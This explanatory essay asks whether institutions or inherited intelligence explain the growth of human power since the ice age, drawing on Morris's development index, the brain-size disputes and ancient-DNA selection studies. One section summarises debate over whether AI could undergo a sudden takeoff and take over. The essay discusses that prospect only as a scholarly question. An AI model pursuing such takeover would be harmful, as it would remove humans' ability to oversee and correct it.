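# Ten thousand years of growing human power with little change in human brains: what it shows about institutions and intelligence

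## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Since the end of the last ice age, human societies have grown enormously in population, wealth and military force, while the human brain seems to have changed little. Anthropologists, economic historians and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have concluded that humans owe their dominance mainly to what societies build up and pass on, especially institutions such as states, markets and religions, and much less to the intelligence of individuals.

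Northern Germany illustrates the contrast. Between about 12,200 and 11,400 years ago, people hunted reindeer at Stellmoor, near present-day Hamburg. The archaeologist Alfred Rust dug there in 1935 and 1936 and found more than 100 pine arrow shafts, along with thousands of reindeer bones and antlers. *Dating the lost arrow shafts from Stellmoor* (Meadows, Heron and colleagues, 2018) describes the shafts as the oldest direct evidence of bow hunting in the world. Each arrow had a main shaft and a foreshaft that slotted together, and Rust thought the joint saved the main shaft when a wounded animal ran off. Nobody knows how many people hunted there together, but present-day foragers live in bands of about 28 adults on average. Germany had about 83.5 million inhabitants at the end of 2025, according to the official figure reported by the broadcaster DW. They share a parliament, courts, tax offices,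 schools and an army, though most of them will never meet. In May 1944 an air raid on Kiel destroyed Rust's arrows in their museum. The hunters had no factories, fuel supplies or chain of command, all of which are needed to bomb a city.

If a newborn from the Stellmoor band and a newborn from modern Hamburg changed places, probably neither society would notice much difference. One child would grow up speaking German and go to school, and the other would learn to follow reindeer and make arrows. This assumes that people's innate capacities have barely changed, as the archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2006) claimed in *Becoming Human*, a lecture to the British Academy. He said that a child born today would be "very little different" in genes, and hence in innate capacities, from one born 60,000 years ago. Not all specialists accept that people have changed so little, and the science magazine *Discover*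 covered the dispute after the anthropologist John Hawks drew attention to Renfrew's claim.

### The argument in steps

The argument concerns the Holocene, the period of warm, stable climate that began about 11,700 years ago and in which farming, cities and states arose. Geologists date its beginning by counting annual layers in an ice core, as the International Commission on Stratigraphy's *GSSP for Holocene Stage* records. The argument has five steps, each of which depends on a further condition.

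1. Human power grew enormously during the Holocene. This holds if population, energy use and military force are fair measures of power, and if they rose by far more than the error in estimates for the distant past.
2. Inherited cognitive capacity hardly changed over the same period. This holds if natural selection left people's inborn mental abilities roughly where they were for some four hundred generations.
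3. So the growth came from something other than a change in inherited capacity. This follows if a slight rise in capacity could not have had a very large effect, for example by carrying people over some threshold.
4. That something is institutions. This holds if institutions explain the growth better than the rival candidates do, among them better tools, accumulated knowledge, larger populations and a kinder climate.
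5. So institutions, not intelligence, drive dominance. This follows if "intelligence" here still means inherited capacity and nothing wider, and if a cause of growth among people of equal capacity would also decide the outcome between beings of unequal capacity.

Writers who use the argument differ in how far down this list they go. Renfrew stops at denying that genes explain the growth, and credits culture in general. He divides human evolution into a "speciation phase", which produced the species and its genome, and a "tectonic phase" (from the Greek word for a carpenter), which began when people dispersed out of Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. Settled life, cities, writing and warfare belong to the later phase, and he infers that the small genetic changes since the dispersal did not determine any of them. He applies the same reasoning to differences between places. Groups that started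 with the same inborn abilities came to live very differently, with some hunting and gathering in Australia until recent times and others building cities in Mesopotamia soon after 4000 BC.

### Power and intelligence

Power, in this argument, is the capacity to change the physical world and to prevail over other groups. A society can have more of one capacity and less of the other. Thirteenth-century China fed far more people than the Mongols did, yet the Mongols conquered it. Power can't be measured directly, so scholars rely on proxies, chiefly population, energy use and military force. Dominance is power relative to another group or species. Population figures give a sense of human dominance over other species. In *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape*, the economic historian Brad DeLong estimates that 75,000 years ago there were perhaps 400,000 humans, on the widest definition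 of "human", and four times as many lions, whereas there are now 8.4 billion people.

"Intelligence" is harder to define, because people use it both for what a baby is born with and for what an adult can do. Inherited cognitive capacity is the part of a person's mental ability that depends on biology and not on upbringing, schooling or tools. Developed cognition is the set of mental skills that people have once upbringing, schooling and tools have had their effect. Renfrew makes much the same distinction. He says that genes largely determine the structure of the brain at birth, and that what children then do strengthens some neural pathways over others, until reading, typing or riding a bicycle becomes automatic.

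If the exchange of newborns works, it is because the two children have about the same inherited capacity. If two adults were exchanged instead, the hunter could not read a street sign in Hamburg or do long multiplication, and the adult from Hamburg could not make an arrow that flew straight. Neither failure would be evidence about what they were born with. The claim that human intelligence has not changed in ten thousand years is about inherited capacity, so it is compatible with the claim that schools have raised intelligence, which is about developed cognition.

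### Institutions

The standard definition of an institution comes from the economic historian Douglass North. His *Institutions* (1991) defines institutions as the "humanly devised constraints" that structure political, economic and social dealings. His *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (1992) calls them "the rules of the game in a society" and lists their components as formal rules, such as constitutions and property law; informal constraints, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct; and enforcement. Enforcement may come from a person's own conscience, from retaliation by the injured party, or from an outsider such as a court.

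North distinguishes institutions from organizations such as firms, political parties and schools, which he compares to players in a game whose rules are the institutions. Organizations learn whatever the rules reward. If piracy brings the highest returns, he observes, they will invest in becoming better pirates. In everyday speech, people also call a state or a church an institution. This looser usage is harmless as long as the word refers to the lasting set of rules, roles and enforcement, which outlives any particular government or clergy.

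North uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain why rules add to a society's power. People who care only about their own wealth will usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when they are few, deal with each other repeatedly, and know how each has behaved before. Cooperation is hard to sustain among large numbers of strangers who meet once. A band of thirty hunters meets the favourable conditions without courts, but people in a country of 83.5 million can trade, lend and work together on a large scale only if something makes cheating less worthwhile or keeping a bargain more rewarding, which is what effective institutions do in North's account.

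### Cumulative culture, and why three words must stay apart

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented the whole. *Cultural evolution* (2015), a chapter in *The Handbook of Evolutionary Psychology*, applies the term only to behaviour more complex and better adapted than anything a lone individual could devise in a lifetime, however intelligent.

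The fate of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition shows how much survival can depend on such knowledge. Franklin sailed in 1845 with two ships, a picked crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada, and every man eventually died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on that island for almost a thousand years. They knew how to sew layered caribou-skin clothing, carve soapstone lamps that burned seal fat, and hunt seals with a harpoon at their breathing holes. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik, and survived. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, treat such episodes as natural experiments, meaning cases in which similar people faced different conditions without a researcher arranging it. Franklin's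 sailors had the same natural intelligence as the Inuit and two years to use it, but they lacked what the Inuit had learned from earlier generations.

Calling everything that people are not born with "institutions" would blur important distinctions, as a second Arctic case in the same paper shows. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. When explorers wintered with the group in 1853 and 1861, they found no kayaks, no bows and arrows and none of the usual three-pronged fishing spears. The Polar Inuit remembered these things but could not make them. Their population fell, although the local streams were full of fish. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and the population grew again.

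The kayak is technology, meaning a physical tool and the method of using it. Knowing how to build one is accumulated knowledge, which died with the people who had it. The burial custom is an institution, a rule that the community kept, and it made the loss of the technology worse. All three are cultural, and inherited capacity played no part in the loss or the recovery. But anyone who wanted to help the Polar Inuit in 1850 would have needed to know which of the three was missing.

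Many of the things that transformed the Holocene combine all three. Renfrew's example is coinage, which appeared in the Aegean in the sixth century BC. Making coins requires tools and metalworking skill. Using them requires a shared understanding that a disc of silver can settle a debt, which Renfrew calls an "institutional fact", a term from the philosopher John Searle. Property is another institutional fact. Many hunter-gatherer peoples, he notes, had no notion of goods that an owner could sell or leave to heirs, and he suggests that the notion developed alongside herds, sown fields and permanent houses. On that account, a change in how people got their food changed their rules.

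The fourth step of the argument is true by definition, and identifies no cause, if "institutions" means everything apart from the brain. In North's sense of the word, the step is a claim about history that evidence could refute, because tools or knowledge might have caused most of the growth in human power. North distinguishes institutions from both. He writes that institutions "together with the technology employed" determine the costs of trading and producing, and he treats skills and knowledge as things organizations invest in when the rules make it profitable.

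### Who uses the argument

In anthropology, the argument is part of a dispute about why humans spread from Africa to almost every habitat on land. The psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker credit "improvisational intelligence", an evolved ability to reason about cause and effect that lets people devise new tools and tactics wherever they go. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this is enough to explain the spread. They argue that the decisive factor was an unusual ability to learn from others. That ability is itself inherited, so biology still has a role in their explanation. They attribute human success to cumulative culture, of which institutions are only a part.

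Economic historians ask a different question, which is why some economies grew and most did not. North describes trade widening from villages, where people knew one another, to distant ports full of strangers. Merchants at first sent relatives along with the cargo. Later trade came to depend on standard weights, notaries, consuls and merchant courts, and large-scale lending developed only once rulers could no longer seize assets at will, as in England after the revolution of 1688. North says most of economic history is a story of societies that failed to produce rules favourable to lasting growth, and he does not regard this progression as natural. DeLong combines this concern with that of the anthropologists. In his account, humans, feeble on their own, became an "anthology intelligence", in which many minds pool what they know, and then looked for institutions to make it work.

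The argument's newest use is in the debate over AI takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far greater ability or power. People who expect a sudden takeoff often point to the gap between chimpanzees and humans, where a larger brain seems to have brought a vast gain in power. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding (2020) replies that the gain came later than this comparison implies. He argues that early humans, like chimpanzees, lacked science and advanced technology, which came from thousands of years of exchange between brains of much the same kind. He concludes that a better "brain" in a single machine is unlikely to bring a sudden takeover on its own. The economist Robin Hanson also doubts that takeoff will be sudden. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) likewise attributes earlier leaps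 in intelligence to new forms of social organization.

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence" from "techne". Intelligence is an individual's cognitive capacity, which has changed little over historical time. Techne is the broader ability to solve problems, including with the help of technology, and it has improved considerably. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does, so they expect machines to overtake humans in it gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of an intelligence explosion, disputed a similar argument by the AI researcher François Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that people who believe in an intelligence explosion equate intelligence with the problem-solving ability of individual agents. Yudkowsky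 replied that he could not see what the word "individual" added.

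## How much did human power grow?

The argument starts from the claim that human power grew so much during the Holocene that no plausible error in the estimates could explain the growth away. Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian at Stanford University, has made one of the most detailed attempts to measure this growth. In *Social Development* (2010), he scored the leading societies of East and West from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. He wanted to know why Western countries came to dominate the world, so he tried to measure "social development", his term for how well societies could feed and house themselves, settle disputes, extend their power over others and resist others' attempts to do the same.

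The historian Kenneth Pomeranz thinks "power" would be a more accurate name for the index. In *How Big Should Historians Think?* (2011), he points out that a society may change its surroundings drastically without controlling what happens next: "having a big wrecking ball does not constitute control". If he is right, the index suits the argument about institutions better than its name would lead readers to expect.

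### How Morris assigns the points

The index scores four traits, each out of 250 points: energy capture, organization, war-making capacity and information technology. The region that did best on a trait in 2000 gets the full 250 points, and all other scores on that trait are proportional to it. Energy capture, for example, is all the food, fuel and raw materials a society obtains, per person per day. Americans captured about 230,000 kilocalories each per day in 2000, so one point equals 920 kilocalories.

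Morris measures organization by the population of a society's largest city, reasoning that a society must be able to supply and govern a big city to have one. Tokyo, with 26.7 million people, sets the maximum score. Each point therefore stands for 106,800 residents, as Morris (2013) explained in *The Measure of Civilization*, a talk on his book of the same name. When an audience member objected that city size might be a poor sign of organization, he replied that ancient Rome was a "dysfunctional nightmare", but that no earlier society could have kept a million people in one place.

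Measuring war-making capacity takes much more judgement. Morris gives the United States 250 points in 2000 and works backwards by ratios. From comparisons of weapons, armies and supply, he estimates that Western forces in 2000 had 50 times the capacity of those in 1900, which had ten times the capacity of those in 1800. For example, the standard British rifle of 1900 normally fired 20 to 30 rounds a minute, while an American M16 fires 700 to 950. By 1966 a single Soviet missile could carry more than 30 times the explosive power that American bombers had dropped on Germany in the Second World War. Morris calls the ratio of 50 to 1 a "guesstimate" and thinks 100 to 1 is just as plausible.

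The information technology score multiplies two numbers. The first reflects how many men and women could read, write and calculate, and how well. The second reflects the available technology, and is 2.5 for the electronic media of 2000, 0.05 for the telegraphs and telephones of 1900, and 0.01 for everything earlier. Morris gives societies without any written notation a score of zero. He reasons that human brains are the same everywhere, so he sees no measurable difference between one purely oral culture and another. Because he built this assumption into the index, the index can't be used as evidence that brains are alike.

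Each score is for the most developed region of its time, which Morris calls the core. The Western core was in southwest Asia in 14,000 BCE, the central Mediterranean in 1 CE, Britain and France in 1800 and the United States in 2000. The Eastern core was in China for almost the whole period, though Japan sometimes joined or replaced China.

| Western core | 14,000 BCE | 1 CE | 1800 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
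| Energy per person per day (kilocalories) | 4,000 | 31,000 | 38,000 | 230,000 |
| Energy capture (points) | 4.36 | 33.78 | 41.41 | 250.00 |
| Organization (points) | 0.00 | 9.36 | 8.43 | 156.37 |
| War-making capacity (points) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 250.00 |
| Information technology (points) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 250.00 |
| Total | 4.36 | 43.30 | 50.63 | 906.37 |
| *Total for the Eastern core* | 4.36 | 34.20 | 49.78 | 564.83 |

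How much human power grew depends heavily on the measure. Energy per person in the Western core rose about 57-fold, and the total score about 208-fold. The largest settlement in the East had about 1,000 people in 4000 BCE, and Tokyo is about 27,000 times that size. War-making capacity in the West has risen 25,000-fold since 3000 BCE, when it first reached the minimum score of 0.01. Even the smallest of these increases is very large, but treating any one of them as the growth of human power would be misleading.

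### More people, or more energy for each?

Energy per person doesn't account for population growth. A society's total energy is its population multiplied by its energy per person, so the total grows by the product of their growth factors.

Morris puts energy capture in the Western core at 5,000 kilocalories per person per day in 10,000 BCE, close to the start of the Holocene. The rise to 230,000 is a factor of 46. For population, DeLong's estimates give 400,000 people 75,000 years ago and 8.4 billion now, a factor of 21,000. Some of that growth came before the Holocene. Suppose, for illustration, that the population had already risen tenfold by the time the Holocene began, to 4 million. The calculation then runs as follows:

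- population: 8.4 billion ÷ 4 million = 2,100, or about 11 doublings;
- energy per head: 230,000 ÷ 5,000 = 46, or about 5.5 doublings;
- total energy: 2,100 × 46 = about 97,000, or about 16.5 doublings.

On these figures, two-thirds of the doublings came from population growth and one-third from each person having more energy. The starting population is assumed, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. The two would have contributed equally only if about 180 million people had been alive at the start of the Holocene, more than 450 times DeLong's figure for 75,000 years ago. The calculation also treats everyone alive today as if they used as much energy as an American. Pomeranz notes from World Bank figures for 2008 that Americans used 43 times as much per head as Bangladeshis. Using a true world average would lower the factor of 46 and make population growth even more important.

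Morris's account of early farming helps explain why so much of the growth in human power came from population growth. Domesticated crops produced more food per hectare, but people used the surplus largely to raise more children. Food per head fell back towards subsistence, and skeletons suggest that early farmers were on the whole less healthy than the foragers before them. The economic historian Gregory Clark has concluded that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person 100,000 years earlier. Morris disagrees, because this ignores the slow accumulation of goods other than food. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, for example, archaeologists found flimsy huts from about 12,000 BCE beneath a small but sturdy mudbrick house from about 8000 BCE. Even if Clark were right about living standards, power would still have grown, because a ruler with a million poor subjects can do things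 that a band of thirty healthy hunters cannot.

### When the growth came

In absolute terms, almost all of the growth is recent. The Western score rose by 902 points between 14,000 BCE and 2000 CE, and 856 of those points (95 per cent) came after 1800. So did 85 per cent of the growth in energy per head.

Growth looks less lopsided in proportional terms. Energy per head rose 9.5-fold in the nearly 16,000 years before 1800 and sixfold in the 200 years after it. A little over half of the doublings therefore came before 1800, at about one every 4,900 years, compared with one every 77 years since. Morris prefers this way of counting and describes growth since 1800 as an extreme case of a process that had been speeding up for thousands of years. Pomeranz asks why Morris should deny that modern history is a break with the past when Morris's own index behaves so differently in the last century or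 two.

Energy per head in the Western core took about 10,500 years to rise from 4,000 to 11,000 kilocalories. It then rose by nearly the same factor, to 31,000, in the 3,500 years after 3500 BCE, when states were forming and spreading across the region. That is what one would expect if states made societies more powerful. But growth stopped after 1 CE, although there were still many states. Neither Rome nor China under the Song dynasty, a thousand years later, got much above 30,000 kilocalories, which Morris treats as the limit for any society without fossil fuels. Energy use passed that limit only in the eighteenth century, when British entrepreneurs learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion. Fossil fuels supplied about 7,000 of the 38,000 kilocalories per head in 1800, and about 41,000 of the 92,000 in 1900. States may have been necessary for this later growth, but they had existed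 for some five thousand years without producing it.

Human power also shrank at times. Between 100 and 700 CE, as the Roman Empire broke up, Morris's score for the West fell by a third, and it did not recover fully until the eighteenth century. Energy per head dropped by about a fifth, while war-making capacity dropped by two-thirds and the largest city shrank from about a million people to about 125,000. If Morris's estimates are anywhere near right, people kept most of their ability to farm, build and make things, but lost much more of their ability to act together in large numbers. The failure of institutions is an obvious possible explanation, but it did not happen in isolation. Morris finds that mass migration, epidemic disease, state failure, the breakdown of long-distance trade and climate change were present in every great collapse.

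In China, military power seems to have grown mainly through better organization. In the seventh century BCE, an army of 10,000 was still a sizeable force there. By about 250 BCE, the state of Qin was fielding hundreds of thousands of men. Better equipment explains part of the gain in strength, since cavalry replaced chariots and siege methods improved, but iron weapons did not become normal until after 200 BCE. Morris considers the organizational changes more important. Rulers stopped relying on aristocrats to bring their own followers and began to tax and conscript free peasants directly.

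### How wrong could the figures be?

Morris started from a diagram that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971, which gave six estimates of energy use, from proto-humans to modern Americans, without sources. He adjusted these estimates using evidence from wages, house remains, crop yields and, where possible, traces of pollution in ice cores and peat bogs. He writes that combining such different kinds of evidence "calls for constant guesswork", and that he would probably get different scores if he started again.

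The earliest figure is one of the firmest. People need about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day to survive. Morris reasons that foragers in southwest Asia around 14,000 BCE must have captured about another 2,000 in fuel, clothing, tools and shelter, because their remains would be noticeably poorer or richer if they had captured much less or much more. Present-day foragers in the tropics, who have very simple belongings, capture 4,000 to 5,000 kilocalories a day in total.

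Morris tests his index by asking how large the errors would have to be to change the overall pattern. If he has set all Western scores 10 per cent too low and all Eastern scores 10 per cent too high, or the other way round, the West still leads for most of the period and the East for at least several centuries. Errors of 20 per cent would change this pattern, but they would also imply things Morris finds incredible, such as that Rome in 1 CE was only five points behind industrial Japan in 1900. The test is weaker than it looks because it relies on historians' sense of what is credible, which is also the source of many of the scores. As Currie observed in *Developing Scales of Development* (2014), the scales are so arbitrary that it is hard to say whether 10 or 20 per cent is a realistic margin of error.

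Those margins concern the ranking of East and West, however. The argument about institutions needs only the overall growth, which would still be large even if the errors were much bigger. For the rise in energy per head to be tenfold instead of 57-fold, ice-age foragers would have to have used 23,000 kilocalories a day, which is Morris's figure for city-dwellers in the eastern Mediterranean in 500 BCE. War-making capacity is much less certain, and Morris allows that his score for 1800 could be about four times too high. Correcting that error would strengthen the claim, because the growth since 1800 would then be some 1,900-fold instead of 500-fold.

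Another complaint is about the weights. Morris gives the four traits equal weight because he sees no reason to favour any of them, but in practice energy supplies 75 to 90 per cent of the total score at most dates before industrialization. This is because war-making and information technology grew so fast after 1900 that every earlier society scores next to nothing on them. Pomeranz gives the example of 1800, when the West captured 6 per cent more energy per head than the East. This small and doubtful difference adds over four times as many points to the West's score as its entire gain in war-making between 3000 BCE and the age of Napoleon.

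Morris answers that energy alone would give much the same picture, and that the pattern also holds if he takes logarithms of the scores before adding them, which reduces energy's influence. Currie considers the populations of the largest cities the most objective of Morris's data, and finds that they show nearly the same rises and falls for East and West as the full index. But city size is an imperfect measure, because the largest city was hardly bigger in 1800 than in Roman times, even though, as Pomeranz says, the share of people living in towns had clearly risen.

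Pomeranz also doubts that modest differences in energy use mean anything. North Korea captures nearly twice as much energy per person as the Philippines, and few people would call it twice as capable. This objection weakens fine comparisons between societies, but it has little effect on a contrast as large as that between the Stellmoor hunters and modern Germany.

The index's use of leading regions matters more. Morris argues that an average for the whole West in 1900 would combine industrial England with Mexican peons and Australian ranchers, and would do little to explain why the West ruled. That is reasonable for his question, but as a measure of humanity, the index tracks only the most powerful societies of each age and overstates the change for most people.

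The index cannot explain the growth. Currie notes that its scores show development rising sharply during the industrial revolution, but they don't help anyone choose between explanations or work out what institutions contributed. He recommends keeping the traits separate and testing which changed first, as the historical databank Seshat allows. Organization is also one of the index's four components, so citing a rising total as proof that organization made societies powerful is partly circular.

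### Power before farming

Humans became dominant before they had farms or states. The people who dispersed from Africa were foragers, and their equipment let them live in cold places. Morris cites genetic studies of lice which suggest that people wore fitted clothes at least 50,000 years ago, and studies of foot bones which suggest that they regularly wore shoes by 40,000 years ago. They also built buildings that held the heat of a fire.

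The index barely reflects any of this, and energy use per person may be the wrong measure of it. Neanderthals, who needed a lot of energy and ate a lot of meat, used an estimated 3,000 to 5,500 kilocalories a day. Morris's figure for modern humans at the end of the ice age is 4,000, which is within that range, yet only modern humans survived. The scores also barely reflect foragers' effect on the land. Pomeranz notes that hunter-gatherers, who score extremely low, may reshape whole landscapes by burning them.

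Morris credits intelligence with humans' earliest successes. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, *Whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, he said that more intelligent species with bigger brains repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones during human evolution. He offered this as an analogy for AI and did not argue for it in detail, so it isn't strong evidence. But it shows that someone can believe human power grew enormously during the Holocene without believing that institutions made humans dominant in the first place.

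Some foragers may have had elaborate institutions. More than 30,000 years ago at Sungir, about 150 miles northeast of Moscow, people buried their dead in clothes sewn with thousands of beads, each cut and drilled by hand. They spent hundreds of hours straightening mammoth tusks to put in the graves. They buried children the same way. Morris says that if the graves dated from 2000 BCE, archaeologists would automatically take them for those of a powerful chief and his family, with rank passing from parent to child.

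Archaeologists disagree about how to interpret such sites. The theory Morris calls probably the most popular holds that a few places were so rich in wild food that a handful of people could monopolize it and become something like chiefs, but without farming they could never become kings. On this theory, the available energy limited the institutions people could have. The rival view is that people could have lived in complex societies at any time but for most of the past chose not to.

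States, markets and writing came far too late to have started human dominance. If institutions did start it, they must have been the customs, taboos and sharing rules of small bands, which fit North's definition but leave few traces in the ground. The effect of institutions on human power is much easier to test for the last five or six thousand years, because institutions from that period left walls, tax records and laws.

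## Did human brains stay the same?

The growth in human power counts against a biological explanation only if inherited cognitive capacity stayed about the same while power grew. Researchers can't test the cognitive abilities of people who died 5,000 years ago, so they study skulls, which show roughly how large a brain was, and DNA from ancient remains, which shows which genetic variants people carried.

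### Have brains shrunk?

DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, gathered 985 measurements of the space inside the skull, from apes almost ten million years ago to recent people, and looked for dates when the trend changed. Brain growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago and slowed about 1.5 million years ago. Brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago, with a margin of error from 5,000 to 1,000 years ago. On these figures, brains shrank fifty times as fast as they had once grown.

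The team suggests that social life made large brains less necessary. Brains use a lot of energy, and people who can store knowledge outside their heads and make decisions in groups may manage with smaller ones. If so, institutions helped shrink brains as well as substituting for bigger ones. The evidence is thin. It rests on the date of the decline and on a comparison with ants, and complex societies are associated with larger brains in some ant species and smaller ones in others.

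Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, reanalysed the data and found no decline. They object mainly to the sampling. Of the 987 skulls they count in the dataset, 578 date from the last hundred years and only 23 from 5,000 to 1,000 years ago, when the shrinking supposedly began. Those 23 come from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. Complex societies arose in these places at different times, so any decline they caused should have begun at different times too. At least 165 of the recent skulls belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers, whose societies had never taken up farming.

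Villmoare and Grabowski replaced the skulls from each century with their average so that recent skulls would not dominate the data. The trend was then flat over both the past 300,000 years and the past 30,000.

DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this method gives one odd skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They also revised their data, dropping one disputed collection and adding 13 skulls from the period with few skulls. In the new dataset, ice-age *Homo sapiens* averages 1,458 cubic centimetres and recent people 1,304. The team puts the overall loss at 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, the same range Henneberg found in 2004 from measurements of about 14,000 skulls.

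The two sides are partly answering different questions. Comparing ice-age skulls with modern ones is enough to test whether brains shrank, but dating the change requires plenty of skulls from the time between, and researchers have few. Averaging by century also leaves so few data points that a flat trend is weak evidence of no change. The comparison of ice-age with modern skulls is weak in another way, because it treats 136 surviving ice-age skulls as a fair sample of the people of that time. But the result doesn't depend on an unusually low modern figure. DeSilva's team calculates a modern average of 1,345 from the sources their critics cited, and that would still mean a loss of 113. Some decline since the ice age is likely, but the date of 3,000 years ago is uncertain.

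Even if we knew for certain how brain size had changed, we would learn little about ability. Albert Einstein's brain had a volume equivalent to about 1,291 cubic centimetres, below the present world average of roughly 1,330. Neanderthals of the last ice age averaged 1,459, almost exactly the same as the *Homo sapiens* who outlived them. Brain size also depends partly on body size, and people became smaller after the ice age, though the anthropologist John Hawks has estimated that smaller bodies explain only about 22 cubic centimetres of the decrease in brain size.

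Skulls show that brains stayed the same size or shrank while human power grew, so bigger brains can't explain the growth. But two brains of equal volume may work very differently, and we can't tell from skulls whether they did.

### What a polygenic score adds up

DNA offers a more direct test, although it too depends on a proxy. In a genome-wide association study, geneticists compare the DNA of a very large number of living people with a trait such as height or intelligence test score. They estimate how much higher or lower the trait tends to be in people with each genetic variant. For traits like these, nearly all the estimates are tiny.

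To calculate a polygenic score, researchers multiply the estimated effect of each genetic variant by the number of copies a person carries (none, one or two), then add the results. Suppose three variants have estimated effects of +3, +1 and −2. Someone with two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third would score 6 + 0 − 2 = 4. Real scores for behavioural traits use many hundreds of variants or more.

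The estimates are associations, so a variant may be correlated with a trait without causing it. For example, a variant that happens to be common in a region with good schools will be correlated with high test results even if it has no effect on the brain. Most of the disagreement about polygenic scores comes from this problem.

### How to look for selection in ancient DNA

The largest study of this kind so far is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, by Akbari, Perry and colleagues, published in *Nature* in April 2026. The team analysed the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years, along with that of 6,438 modern people. They looked for directional selection, which is natural selection that keeps pushing the frequency of a genetic variant in the same direction.

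Migration makes selection hard to detect. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas moved into Europe, and 40 to 80 per cent of the DNA there soon came from them. Their arrival changed the frequency of almost every genetic variant, whether or not it was useful. The team estimates that directional selection accounts for only about 2 per cent of the changes in frequency it observed. Most of the rest came from migration, mixing and chance.

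To separate selection from migration, the team fitted this equation to the polygenic scores:

y = α + γt + g + e

Here y is a person's score, t is when the person lived, and α is a constant. The term g is the part of the score expected from the person's genetic similarity to everyone else in the dataset, and e is random error. The key term is γ, the change in the average score over 10,000 years after adjusting for ancestry. If migration alone had changed the scores, g would account for the change and γ would be close to zero.

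The team worked in the laboratory of Harvard geneticist David Reich, who compares the method to watching an archipelago. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, he describes many small populations, such as one in Britain for a few centuries and another in Hungary, each fairly isolated between great migrations. If a variant becomes slightly more common in nearly all of them, chance is an unlikely explanation.

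The team found 479 places in the genome where they estimated the probability of directional selection at more than 99 per cent. Many of the strongest signals involve immunity. One variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost zero to about 9 per cent of the population, then fell to about 3 per cent over the last 3,000 years, perhaps because tuberculosis had become widespread. So human evolution did not stop when farming began. But geneticists don't yet know what made each variant useful, as Dutchen noted in *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution* (2026).

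### The score for intelligence tests

The score that predicts intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations (SD) over ten thousand years, with a standard error of 0.12. The SD here measures how widely the score varies among modern people. The related scores for household income and years of schooling also rose, by 1.12 and 0.63 SD.

Reich says the rise was fastest between about 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at roughly 2 SD per 10,000 years, which would come to 0.4 SD over that period. After that, the trend gradually disappears.

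Akbari and colleagues ran two checks to test whether hidden differences in ancestry had produced this result. Both focused on years of schooling, because the studies of that trait are the largest. In one check, they replaced the European estimates of each variant's effect with estimates from East Asia. Ancestry patterns in East Asia are unrelated to those in ancient Europe, so a false signal in one should not line up with the other. The rise appeared again, and chance would produce a result this strong less than once in 10,000 tries.

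The other check used studies of families. Chance determines which of a parent's variants a child inherits, so comparisons within families remove most of the effects of region and class. The rise appeared here too, but weakly. Chance alone would produce results like these about two or three times in a hundred, and the team had tested many traits.

They found no sign of selection on the score for brain volume. That fits poorly with the idea that natural selection shrank brains, at least in this part of the world. A worse diet or smaller bodies could still have reduced brain size without such selection.

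The checks make it likely that selection favoured something, but they don't show that it favoured intelligence, as Akbari and colleagues are careful to say. For most of the period nobody could read or take a test. The variants that raised the scores for intelligence, income and schooling overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection on metabolism might have raised the intelligence score too. When the team split the schooling score into cognitive and non-cognitive parts, they found that both had risen but could not tell which had risen more.

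Reich has suggested that the real target of selection may have been a tendency to plan ahead or put off rewards, though he describes this explanation as hand-waving. The schooling score is closely linked to the age at which women have their first child. In a study of twentieth-century Iceland, the score fell by about 0.1 SD in a century, and Reich says that controlling for that age removes the whole decline.

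### How many test points might that be?

Intelligence tests have an SD of 15 points, so it is tempting to multiply 0.74 by 15 and conclude that people gained 11 points. But 0.74 is a change in the score, which is only a partial guide to how people do on tests. If r is the correlation between the two, the predicted change is:

points gained = 15 × 0.74 × r

On the high reading, the score tracks test ability perfectly (r = 1), so the gain is 15 × 0.74 = 11.1 points.

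The **low reading** counts only the variation that genes can explain in family data. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, an article in the genetics newsletter The Infinitesimal, puts this share at 12 to 19 per cent for cognitive performance in one large study. At 12 per cent, r is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35, and the gain is 15 × 0.74 × 0.35, or about 4 points.

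Allowing for the standard error widens the range to between 3 and 15 points. Even these aren't strict limits. A real score captures only part of the genetic variation, which would lower the figure. Selection might also have favoured helpful variants that the score misses, which would raise the figure. If selection was really acting on metabolism or the timing of births, the gain in ability might be zero.

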